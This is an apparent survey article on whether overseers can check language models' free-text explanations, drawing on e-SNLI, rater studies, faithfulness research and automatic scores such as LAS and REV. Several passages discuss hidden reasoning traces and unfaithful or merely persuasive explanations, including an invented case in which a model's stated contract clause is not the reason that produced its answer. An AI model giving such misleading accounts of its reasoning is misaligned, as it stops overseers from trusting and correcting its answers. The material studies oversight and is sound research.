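# Whether human overseers can check the explanations that AI models write

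## What it means to check a model's explanation

A free-text explanation is prose that an AI model writes to support an answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, routinely write such explanations. A model that flags a flaw in a program will usually give a reason, and a model that answers a question about a contract will often cite a clause. People then approve or reject the answer partly based on those reasons. "Checking" a reason can mean several different tasks, and how well people can do it depends on which task is meant.

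### Explanations, traces and summaries

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of explanations and finds three main formats. Highlights mark the words of the input that matter for the answer. Structured explanations follow rules about their form, such as a chain of linked facts. Free-text explanations, written in prose, have no such limits and can bring in material from outside the input. In one example, the task is to decide whether two sentences conflict, one placing a racing dog on a track and the other placing it in his yard. The free-text explanation is that "a race track is not usually in someone's yard", which a highlight could not express because neither sentence states it. The freedom to add such facts makes prose useful for reasoning tasks but harder to check, because a reader cannot just compare it with the input. Researchers also call these texts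 rationales or justifications, and *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (Kotonya and Toni, 2024) notes that the field has no agreed definition of an explanation.

Explanations also differ in when the model writes them. A model writes a post-hoc explanation after its answer is fixed, and a reasoning trace while working towards its answer. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) prompted models to explain either before or after answering. An explanation that follows the answer cannot have changed it, because the model generates its text from beginning to end. An explanation that precedes the answer could have influenced it, but the order doesn't show that it did, since the model might have given the same answer without it.

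Users of commercial systems rarely see the raw trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns it for the company's Claude models. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but recent Claude models return it only on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes how the company also withholds the raw text and provides a summary on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts. Outsiders can count on reading the full trace only with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

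*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) orders this material by its distance from the model's computation: the internal computation, the raw trace, the processed trace, and the explanation that the user sees. Each step can lose information. A summary may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader could have used to judge how sure the model was, and it may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The final explanation may favour clarity or persuasion over accuracy about the process. The paper's experiments cover only the internal computation and the raw trace, so these are reasoned possibilities rather than measurements.

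A reasoning model usually reaches its answer in a trace that the reader cannot see, before it writes its explanation. The explanation is then post-hoc, even if it is printed above the answer and looks like the reasoning that produced it.

### The overseer's decision

An overseer is a person who must decide whether to accept a model's answer or act on it, such as an engineer approving a code change or a manager reviewing a contract. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction.

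*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the decision to a yes or a no. A reader sees a question and a model's answer and judges whether the answer is correct. In a second condition, the reader also sees the explanation, but never any hidden reasoning. Comparing the two conditions is necessary because a reader may judge an easy answer correctly without the explanation. Scoring right and wrong answers separately is also necessary. If a model is right on 90% of questions, a reader who accepts every answer will be right 90% of the time, but that reader's rate of wrong acceptance, the share of wrong answers accepted as right, will be 100%. Zhu and colleagues use the term "error verifiability" for how well an explanation lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

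Outside an experiment, overseers can usually also investigate for themselves. Their success then depends largely on whether the explanation shows them where to start.

### Three things that checking can mean

Wiegreffe and Marasović describe explanations as answers to the question of why an input has a particular label. That "why" is ambiguous. It can ask what makes the answer correct or what made the model give it, and a busy overseer may only want to know whether the answer is correct at all. So checking an explanation can mean settling any of these:

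- Is the answer right?
- Are the stated reasons true, and do they support the answer?
- Are they the reasons that in fact produced the model's answer?

The overseer's decision depends mostly on whether the answer is right. Sometimes an overseer can check the answer directly, by running the program or reading the contract, and then the explanation hardly matters. More often, the overseer lacks the time or skill to do this and relies on the explanation instead.

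Whether an explanation is true and whether it supports the answer need to be checked separately. Ye and Durrett asked whether an explanation agreed with the source text (factuality) and whether the answer followed from the explanation (consistency). In one of their cases, a model correctly gave the birth dates of George Atzerodt, 1835, and Andrew Johnson, 1808, but then concluded that Atzerodt was older, which contradicts those dates. Overall, the more common failure was an explanation that fitted the answer but got the facts wrong. On a set of simple synthetic puzzles, where OpenAI's InstructGPT gave its answer before explaining it, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent with its answers, but only 51.6% agreed with the facts in the puzzle. InstructGPT is long obsolete, and these rates shouldn't be applied to current systems, but they show that an explanation's consistency with the answer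 is weak evidence that the explanation is true.

An explanation supports an answer when its stated reasons, if true, count in favour of that answer. A reader can often judge this from the explanation and the answer alone. Kotonya and Toni formally define several parts of support: the statements do not contradict one another, none of them depends on itself, each connects to the answer directly or through other statements, and none is superfluous. An explanation with a false premise can pass all of these tests, so the reader needs evidence from outside the explanation to find out whether its premises are true.

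An explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood how the model reached its answer would not need one. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from good results, and give a fictional example. A system supposedly highlights the words in a text that mattered to its decision, but it actually highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so the explanations help them tell whether the system is right and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system decided.

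Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same view and points to the kind of test that would be needed, in which overseers use the explanation to predict what the model would do under changed conditions, then make those changes and check the prediction.

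Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true. It settles none of the three questions, but readers rely on it when they have no way to settle them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) ties plausibility to the explainer's aim of persuading, which the person receiving the explanation may not share. In the reoffending case, Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome for the judge, because the judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

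### The three criteria

Researchers have judged explanations by whether they add new information, point to specific evidence, and do more than restate the input or the answer. These criteria draw on the instructions that Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) gave the crowd workers who wrote explanations for the *e-SNLI* dataset.

The criteria are meant to ensure that an explanation gives a reviewer something to test. A vacuous explanation only restates the question and the answer in one sentence. It cannot be false unless the answer is also false, so reading it will never expose an error. An explanation that cites a page or a line of code makes a separate claim that the reviewer can check. If the reviewer finds that this claim is false, they have a reason to distrust the answer.

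The criteria require the text to contain a claim and a pointer. They do not require the claim to be true, the pointer to lead to the material described, or either to have played any part in producing the answer. Text can also meet some of the criteria without meeting others. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that retrieve documents and cite them. In one example, the question is how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spends in a coma. The answer has citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", which don't help answer the question, but none on "three months", the information the user wanted.

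### An invented example: leaving a contract early

In an invented case, a manager gives a model a three-year cleaning contract and asks whether the company may end it after one year. The model answers yes and adds one of five explanations.

- Explanation A: the company may end the contract early because the contract allows early termination.
- Explanation B: cleaning firms normally let customers leave after the first year. The model gives no source.
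- Explanation C: clause 12.3 lets either party leave on 90 days' notice. The clause does exactly that.
- Explanation D: the same sentence as C, word for word, but in this contract clause 12.3 forbids either party to leave before the three years are up.
- Explanation E: the same sentence and the same contract as C. This time the manager's request included the remark that "our lawyer is sure we can get out of this", and the remark produced the answer. Without it the model would have answered no.

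The table shows which criteria each explanation meets, and what a manager with the contract at hand could settle by reading.

| | Adds new information | Points to specific evidence | Avoids restating | Is the answer right? | Are the reasons true, and do they support it? | Are they the model's reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | Only by reading the whole contract | There is no separate reason to check | Cannot settle |
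| B | Yes | No | Yes | Only by reading the whole contract | Cannot settle truth from the contract; weak support | Cannot settle |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely: it appears right | Settled: yes | Cannot settle |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely: it appears wrong | Settled: no | Cannot settle |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely: it appears right | Settled: yes | Cannot settle |

A helps the manager no more than a bare "yes" would. B is a harder case for the criteria. It adds information found in neither the question nor the contract, so on a strict reading of "new information" it does better than C, which repeats part of the input. But the manager would have to research the cleaning trade to check whether B is true, and even then trade custom would not determine what this contract allows.

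C is the hoped-for case. The manager turns to clause 12.3, reads a few lines and finds the reason true and relevant. "Largely" is still the right word for the answer itself, because another clause might restrict 12.3. The same caution applies to D, where another clause might allow the company to leave.

C and D are worded identically, so a score based only on wording cannot distinguish them, and neither can a manager who doesn't have the contract. A manager who has it can find the difference in a minute, but checking takes longer when the evidence is technical. Li and colleagues report a real case like D, in which a model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. A jury of three language models with access to the code and a reference answer unanimously accepted the analysis. A human audit and an independent expert both rejected it,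 because the functions the claim concerned all stop at the same null character, so the supposed shortfall cannot arise.

The contract does not help to distinguish C from E. Wallat and colleagues describe the same problem with a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document. The output would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or answered from memory and then found a document that agreed. To detect E, someone would have to go beyond reading the explanation and experiment on the model, by asking the question again without the lawyer's remark and checking whether the answer changes.

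Accepting E does no harm for this contract, because the clause exists and the company may leave. It matters if the manager uses E to predict the model's answers in other cases, because E is a poor guide to them. Researchers call an explanation's usefulness for such predictions its simulatability. E suggests that the model answers yes when a clause permits leaving. Given another contract with the same hopeful remark but no such clause, the model may well answer yes again, with something like B or D as its reason.

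## Where the criteria come from and how explanations score on them

The three criteria grew out of research on natural language inference, a task in which a person or a model reads two sentences and decides how they relate. The first sentence, the premise, is assumed to be true. The second, the hypothesis, may follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). If the premise is that a man leans over a pickup truck, the hypothesis that a man is touching a truck counts as an entailment. The task suits the study of explanations because all the evidence is in the two sentences and most people can judge it without training. Writers are also tempted to restate the sentences, because these already contain most of the words that an explanation needs.

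### Rules for human writers

Camburu and colleagues built e-SNLI by adding explanations to SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. They hired 6,325 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, showed them sentence pairs with their labels, and asked why each label held. They told workers to focus on what was not obvious and to skip whatever the two sentences had in common. For an entailment, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise did not already contain, while one good reason was enough for a neutral or contradiction label. An explanation also had to make sense on its own, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women".

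Software in the worker's browser enforced some of these criteria. It blocked any explanation that was shorter than three tokens (roughly, words) or that copied the premise or the hypothesis. Before writing, workers had to highlight the words they considered essential. Their explanation then had to use at least half of those words and some they had not highlighted, because Camburu and colleagues thought that a correct explanation must state a link between the key words. A program can confirm that an explanation contains the word "stick" and is not a copy, but not that it makes a useful point about the stick.

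Some workers wrote explanations that passed the checks but explained nothing. When the researchers graded 1,000 explanations by hand, they repeatedly found the same few templates, which join the two sentences without stating what connects them. The table shows three of these templates filled in for sentence pairs from the dataset, next to what the workers wrote for those pairs. The first two templates are shortened.

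| Label | Template | Template filled in | Worker's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis] | Just because a woman stands behind a laughing child doesn't mean a young mother is playing with her daughter | "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." |
| Contradiction | It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis] | It can either be an adult holding a stick or an adult walking away empty-handed | "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." |
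| Entailment | [premise] implies [hypothesis] | A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck implies a man is touching a truck | "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." |

The first two workers identify the detail that determines the label. The third explanation barely differs from its template. It omits the orange vest and doesn't explain why leaning over a truck means touching it, yet it is one of the paper's opening examples.

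Camburu and colleagues counted template-like explanations as errors. They compiled a list of templates, searched the whole dataset for explanations fewer than ten edits away from one of them, and collected replacements for the matches, which made up 11% of the total. The final error rate was 9.62%, with partial credit for explanations that gave only some of the required reasons. Entailment had the highest error rate, at 19.55%, compared with 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral. This was partly because workers had an incentive to keep their explanations short and often gave one reason where several were necessary, and partly because the hypothesis in many entailment pairs is almost a part of the premise, so workers just repeated it. There may be little else to write in such pairs, so the ban on restating is hardest to follow when the answer is most obvious and a reader least needs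 an explanation.

Certain words in SNLI hypotheses hint at the label. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" mostly occur in contradictions. In a further experiment, Camburu and colleagues trained a model that saw only the hypothesis, and it still labelled 66 of the first 100 test pairs correctly. A matching model that had to write explanations from the hypothesis alone scored only 6.83 out of 100. This is a good reason to want explanations, since the shortcut often produced the right label but rarely the right explanation. The models were small by later standards, so the tenfold gap may not hold for systems that write fluent explanations of nearly anything.

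The same paper warns that a true and informative explanation can still leave the reader to work out which answer it supports. For example, "a woman is a person" explains why "a woman is in the park" entails that a person is in the park, but it explains equally well why the same premise contradicts the claim that nobody is there.

Camburu and colleagues graded explanations from a model that chose a label and then explained it. Of 100 test pairs, they graded only the 80 that the model had labelled correctly, reasoning that it would not produce a correct explanation for a wrong label. The explanations scored 34.68%. This is a reasonable way to grade the writing, but it leaves out the wrong answers, which are the ones an overseer most needs help with. Later rating studies mostly left them out too.

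### Why people restate

Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, doubts that more rules would fix the problem, because people often can't explain what they can easily judge. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why. People also misreport their own reasoning. An admissions officer may cite an applicant's merits to justify a preference based on race. And everyday explanations leave out most of the steps, so an explanation of a simple inference may state only the conclusion.

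Two explanations that Tan takes from e-SNLI fail in opposite ways. In the first example, the premise is that men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival, and the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival. The explanation, "The men are attending the festival," only restates the hypothesis. In the second, the premise describes bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, and the hypothesis is that the bikers are on a stone road. The worker wrote that the presence of spectators implies a bike competition, which adds information and refers to a detail of the premise but is irrelevant to the hypothesis.

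Tan also argues that pointing to evidence does not by itself explain an answer, since it does not show how the evidence leads to the answer. For example, the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 might be supported by two sentences, one introducing the album and one beginning "It was released on July 1, 1997". The reader still has to work out that "it" is the album. This may not matter to an overseer who wants to know whether the date is right, since they can read the two sentences and make the connection unaided. Pointing to evidence can therefore help people check a claim even when it explains the claim poorly.

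### The criteria as instructions

Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, turned the criteria into explicit instructions. Their dataset, LiveNLI, contains 1,415 explanations of 122 sentence pairs, written by 48 native English speakers. The writers were told to include new information and to refer to specific parts of the sentences, not simply repeat them. The instructions also listed some of the old templates and explained how to replace them with claims that somebody could dispute. Instead of writing "Just because X doesn't mean Y", a writer had to give circumstances in which X does not mean Y. A writer who found a statement ambiguous had to spell out its possible meanings.

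The e-SNLI workers explained a label that came with each pair, whereas LiveNLI's writers chose their own labels and could choose more than one. The researchers also mostly picked pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically palatable, and the hypothesis is that this stance has won him a very large pundit following. One writer judged the hypothesis true, because "most pundits" could mean a very large following. Another chose neutral, because there might be only three pundits, two of whom follow him. A third judged it false, because a single event would not win anyone a large following overnight. All three explanations engage with the detail of the sentences, and the second and third add a consideration that neither sentence contains. But they support different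 answers, so a reader can't use the criteria alone to decide which one to accept.

Jiang and colleagues then had a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, label and explain such pairs. The model gave its label before its explanation in one set-up and after it in the other. One of the researchers rated the explanations for 35 pairs without knowing which set-up had produced them.

| Share of explanations that | Label first (70 explanations) | Explanation first (68 explanations) |
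|---|---|---|
| read the sentences in a reasonable way | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| support the label | 81.4% | 80.9% |
| are "specific" | 37.1% | 38.2% |
| add new information | 5.7% | 10.3% |

About four in five explanations supported their label, but only about 60% both supported it and read the sentences reasonably. Fewer than two in five went beyond restating the sentences. The figures for new information rest on four explanations in one column and seven in the other, too few to make the gap between the columns meaningful. Because the table covers one rater's scores for one long-obsolete model, it is best read as a record of how such systems used to fail.

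The "specific" rating also merges two of the three criteria. An explanation counts as specific if it explains the label in detail rather than generically describing what the sentences state. In the cleaning-contract example, the remark about the customs of the cleaning trade would probably pass because it is more than a restatement, even though it points to nothing in the contract. The share of GPT-3's explanations that pointed to particular evidence could therefore be lower than the table suggests.

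Some of the specific explanations were also bad. One premise describes parents who put their children in day care and miss out on the bonding process, and the hypothesis is that the day care is perfect for the children. GPT-3 labelled this a contradiction and explained that care and bonding are different, and that one cannot infer that a day care provides bonding. Jiang and colleagues rated this explanation as specific and reasonable but as failing to support the label, because if one cannot infer something, the right label is neutral. They also rated as specific another explanation of the same pair, which was that the premise never mentioned bonding. The premise does mention it, and a reader with only the two sentences to check would notice the error at once, but a reader checking a forty-page document might not. Jiang and colleagues warn that specific and detailed explanations can manipulate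 people by "giving the impression of correctness and authority".

### What raters reward

In a larger study, *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) tested whether ordinary readers care about the criteria. They used SNLI and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. CommonsenseQA already had two collections of human-written explanations: CoS-E, which is notoriously poor, and ECQA, which other researchers made to improve on it. For a question about what results from applying for a job, the CoS-E explanation is "being employed applying for job".

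When crowd workers compared explanations in pairs, they preferred GPT-3's to the human-written ones in CoS-E by 78.9% to 7.2%, with the rest ties. They preferred GPT-3's and ECQA's about equally often, and e-SNLI's to GPT-3's by 49.6% to 40.7%. GPT-3 did this well only when the researchers wrote careful examples for it to imitate. When the examples came from the existing datasets, workers clearly preferred the explanations in ECQA and e-SNLI to GPT-3's.

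Wiegreffe and colleagues then had three workers rate each explanation on seven qualities. Workers first saw the explanation alone and judged whether it was factual, whether they could judge its truth without more context (generality), and whether it was grammatical. They then saw the question and answer, and judged whether the explanation added facts or reasoning that neither contained, whether the addition was relevant to the answer, and whether there was enough of it. Last, they judged whether the explanation was acceptable overall. The question about new information was meant to catch vacuous explanations. On that question, scored from −1 to 1, GPT-3's explanations averaged 0.1 for both tasks, compared with 0.6 for the human-written explanations in ECQA and 0.2 for those in e-SNLI.

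Workers were hardly more likely to find an explanation acceptable if it contained new information. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Of all the qualities, grammar correlated most strongly with acceptability, at 0.31.

Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024), in *ACORN*, got nearly the opposite result. They collected ratings of 3,500 explanations of commonsense questions, with five raters for each explanation and eight questions per rating. They trained a statistical model to predict the overall score (one to five stars) from the other ratings. New information accounted for 58% of the model's predictive power, factual accuracy for 20%, and the quality of the writing for only 7%.

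Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether an explanation added anything new, yes or no, and asked about its relevance separately. Brassard and colleagues asked how much new information there was "to support" the answer, with four possible replies, so relevance was part of the rating. The explanations in their study also ranged from near-gibberish to careful prose, which makes any real preference easier to detect. And they hand-picked their 28 raters from the 700 people who took a qualifying test.

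Disagreement among raters probably matters too. Both studies measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The table lists agreement beside the correlations, and for Wiegreffe and colleagues it gives the lowest and highest agreement across five sets of explanations.

| Quality | Correlation with acceptability (Wiegreffe and colleagues) | Agreement (Wiegreffe and colleagues) | Agreement (Brassard and colleagues) |
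|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar or good writing | 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Generality | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.71 | not rated |
| Support for the answer | 0.22 | −0.12 to 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.17 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Right amount of information | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.25 | not rated |
| New information | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.42 | 0.44 |

The workers in the earlier study agreed in their ratings of new information about as often as chance would predict for four of the five sets. A rating that noisy can't correlate strongly with anything, so the correlation of 0.05 is weak evidence that readers are indifferent to new information. Another result in the same paper suggests that they aren't indifferent. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a filter on the acceptability votes and used it to choose the best of five GPT-3 explanations. When the filter chose a different explanation from the one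 GPT-3 would have given by default, its choice tended to contain more new information and support the answer better, although the grammar was slightly worse.

ACORN's raters agreed closely on support because that question was more concrete. They had to name the answer that the explanation argued for, and they nearly always named the same one. They agreed much less on whether the stated facts were true, even for everyday matters such as why a shirt no longer has a hole. An explanation's score also depends partly on who rates it, because some raters are stricter than others. *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs’ Commonsense Reasoning Abilities* (Brassard, 2025) reports that the most lenient ACORN rater gave 3.72 stars on average and the strictest 2.66.

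In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether people notice vacuous explanations. They wrote some by turning each question into a statement with the correct answer filled in, and asked raters which explanation they would give to someone who lacked the background knowledge. When the alternative came from CoS-E, raters rejected both explanations in 92% of cases. When it came from ECQA, they preferred the ECQA explanation in 73% of cases and the vacuous one in 9%. Most people can evidently recognise a vacuous explanation when they can compare it with a fuller one, but an overseer usually sees only one explanation.

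Sun and colleagues also separated background knowledge from "leakage", when an explanation gives the answer away. Their raters judged that about 86% of the ECQA explanations supplied background knowledge and 83% leaked the answer. For CoS-E, the figures were 30% and 43%. Explanations naturally lead to their answers, so leakage isn't a fault. Sun and colleagues asked about it because an explanation with no reasoning can look good just by mentioning the correct answer.

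### Raters who already know the answer

In the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, the workers never had to decide whether an answer was right. The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct answer, and it wrote an explanation. They showed the workers the same answer without the other options and told them to treat it as correct even if they disagreed. They chose this design because, in pilot runs, they had struggled to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it supported. Excluding wrong answers let them measure the quality of the writing without this bias, but it also meant that they could not measure how often workers accept wrong answers.

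The raters in Sun and colleagues' study also knew the correct answer when they compared explanations. LiveNLI is a partial exception because its rater did not see the reference labels. But Jiang and colleagues did not report whether explanations of wrong labels scored lower, and more than one label is defensible for many of their pairs.

In an appendix, Wiegreffe and colleagues came closest to testing how people rate explanations of wrong answers. They had GPT-3 answer the questions itself, and it got 50.8% right on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SNLI. Its explanations received much the same ratings whether it had answered the question correctly or not. All of these explanations argued for the correct answer, so the result shows that GPT-3 could write an acceptable explanation for an answer it would not have chosen. It does not show how readers respond to explanations that defend a wrong answer.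 The researchers concluded that GPT-3's explanations were too unreliable for real use, and noted that explanations of wrong predictions could mislead people.

Later models also readily explain incompatible answers. *EVADE* (2025) describes an experiment in which small open-weight models had to explain each label that could apply to a sentence pair. The models tended to explain all three labels, far more than human annotators did. At most one of the three incompatible labels can be right, so a model's ability to explain an answer is poor evidence that the answer is right.

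Raters can catch an error if they know the subject. ACORN includes a question about why a woman woke up, with sleeping pills and a snoring husband as the options. GPT-3.5 explained that sleeping pills are a direct cause of awakening, whereas a snoring husband is an indirect one. Raters found the explanation well written and relevant, with some new information, but they marked it as false and gave it one star. They could spot the error because it is common knowledge that sleeping pills put people to sleep. A reader who didn't know this could not have found the error from the explanation alone.

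Two recent experiments measured both people's performance and their opinions of the explanations. In the first, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), participants received actionable explanations, "placebic" ones that offer no real help, or none. The actionable explanations significantly improved scores on the task. Answers to the closing survey did not differ significantly between the groups, possibly because many participants did not think the task important enough to need explaining. Researchers who relied on the survey alone might have concluded that placebic explanations were as good as actionable ones.

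The second, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), varied how accurately explanations described a simulated AI system and asked people to predict the system's decisions. People's own ratings matched their success at prediction only when the explanations were fully correct. If that holds more widely, ratings are least informative when an explanation is faulty, which is when an overseer most needs them. The experiment used only one type of explanation, and its system always decided correctly, so it doesn't show what happens when the system is wrong.

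Some evidence links the form of an explanation to whether the answer is correct. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) sorts explanations into types, including "commentary" and "justification". Annotators whose answers were wrong tended to write commentaries, and most justifications accompanied correct answers. This is a correlation across many explanations, and nobody in the study used the type to decide whether to accept a particular answer.

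### Scores for newer models

Vacuous explanations are mostly a problem of older systems. Brassard applied the ACORN questions to several generations of OpenAI models, using GPT-4o instead of human raters. On 200 simple commonsense questions, GPT-4o rated the new information in GPT-4's explanations as "sufficient" in 72% of cases and "ample" in the other 28%. GPT-4o rates new information more generously than people do, averaging 1.31 on a scale from 0 to 3 where human raters averaged 1.11. Even so, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3 is large, and all the models tested are well behind those of late 2026.

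Human ratings of current models on the three criteria are hard to find. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) comes closest, with ratings of correctness. Two reviewers examined 210 explanations of security flaws in program code, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. One judged 97.6% of them fully correct and the other 99.5%, and both judged the rest partly correct. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, an open-weight model, they judged 58.1% and 65.7% fully correct. Across both models, the reviewers gave the same verdict on correctness 83.1% of the time, after reconsidering their disagreements. Their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a kappa of 0.50, on a scale like that of alpha), partly because two people who call nearly everything correct will often agree by luck. The 210 GPT-5.4 explanations covered only 30 pieces of code, and too few of them were flawed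 to show what errors in such explanations look like.

Ratings cannot separate good explanations from bad ones when nearly all of them get top marks. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reports a small check in which three graduate students rated the plausibility of model explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.92 before the models were trained further to make their explanations more consistent with their decisions, and 2.88 afterward. The students could not have seen whether the training had worked, because that depends on processes inside the model.

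As models improved, researchers also began to disagree about whether new information makes an explanation better. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) still rewards explanations of fact-checking verdicts for "new knowledge beyond the claim itself", although a language model now does the scoring. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives its lowest non-redundancy scores to explanations with elements that are not in the input. Read literally, that rule would penalise the remark that people do not usually have a race track in their yard. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) lists both "informativeness", for relevant added details, and "hallucination", for information absent from the source. The same added sentence could count under either heading, and a rater would have to find out whether it is true to decide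 which.

A small comparison illustrates the danger of skipping that step. *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025) had evaluators rate ChatGPT's and human experts' explanations of ten rumours. ChatGPT's explanations scored higher for informativeness (4.13 against 3.81) and persuasiveness (4.12 against 3.67), but about the same for soundness (3.67 against 3.63). Ten rumours are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits Jiang and colleagues' concern that more detail makes explanations more convincing without making them sounder.

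Brassard's figures also suggest that one useful sign of error, an explanation that contradicts the model's answer, disappears as models improve. Pythia-12B, a weak open-weight model, answered only about half of the 200 questions correctly. In 48 of its roughly 100 wrong answers, the explanation supported the correct option, so a reader who compared the explanation with the answer would have noticed the conflict. GPT-4o got seven questions wrong, and by its own rating, all seven explanations supported the wrong answer.

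## Automatic scores for new information

Researchers often need to score more explanations than they could pay people to read. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, had over 250,000 examples to evaluate and used an automatic score. On a small sample, it agreed with one author's scoring 82.5% of the time. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners. Those in industry said they almost always used automated judges for open-ended text because human annotation was often infeasible.

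Early automatic scores such as BLEU count the phrases that an explanation shares with one written by a person. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that such scores can favor an explanation that contradicts the model's answer. If the right answer is A and the model answers B, an explanation that argues for A will look more like the human one and score higher than one that argues for B. The paper proposes measuring whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer.

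### Helping a second model to predict the answer

Their observer is usually another language model, which they call a simulator. It predicts the first model's answer from the question alone, and then from the question and the explanation. An explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. One question in CoS-E asks when people buy more products, and the answer is "economic boom". The human-written explanation, "being able to use", scored −1 because it led the simulator away from a correct prediction.

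An explanation can also help the simulator just by giving the answer away, which is called label leakage. Hase and colleagues test for it by showing the simulator only the explanation, and count the explanation as leaking if the simulator can still predict the answer. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is the average score of the leaking explanations plus the average score of the others, divided by two, so that the larger group doesn't dominate. By this test, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak.

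Wiegreffe and colleagues use a simpler score, which later papers call rationale quality. It is a second model's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it, where accuracy means predicting the correct answer rather than the first model's answer. On e-SNLI, human explanations raised accuracy by 7.77 percentage points, while explanations from a model that produced its answer and explanation together lowered it by 0.86 points.

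Vacuous explanations do well on both LAS and rationale quality. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, "Mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" gives the second model the answer. A real explanation of why cold preserves mushrooms could not score higher, because the model's prediction can only be right or wrong. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on ECQA, the better of the two collections of commonsense explanations. Human explanations scored 0.365 on LAS, vacuous ones 0.425, and a bare statement of the answer 0.506. On rationale quality, the scores were 0.425, 0.402 and 0.432, in the same order.

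### How REV uses a vacuous baseline

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, measure how much more an explanation helps than a vacuous one would. For a question x, an answer y and an explanation r, the calculation has four steps:

1. A program joins x and y into a vacuous explanation, b. In one of the paper's examples, the premise is a dog running in the surf, the hypothesis is that a dog is at the beach, and the label is entailment. The baseline b is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach."
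2. An evaluator model, g', reads only b and assigns a probability to the answer y, written `g'[b](y)`.
3. Another evaluator, g, reads both r and b and assigns its own probability, `g[r,b](y)`.
4. The score is the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities:

`REV = log g[r,b](y) − log g'[b](y)`

Chen and colleagues trained both evaluators, which are versions of Google's language model T5, on correct answers and human explanations. The negative logarithm of an outcome's probability measures how surprising the outcome is. It is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. REV therefore measures how much less surprising the explanation makes the answer, according to the evaluators' probabilities. Averaged over a dataset, it estimates conditional V-information, the extra information about the answer that a particular family of models can extract from the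 explanation.

To illustrate with invented numbers and explanations, suppose g' assigns entailment a probability of 0.5 after reading the baseline about the dog. If the explanation is that surf is made by waves breaking on a shore, g might assign 0.9, for a score of log 0.9 − log 0.5, or about 0.59 in natural logarithms. If the explanation is that some pools have artificial surf, g might assign only 0.2, for a score of about −0.92. An explanation that only repeats the baseline should leave the probability at 0.5 and score zero.

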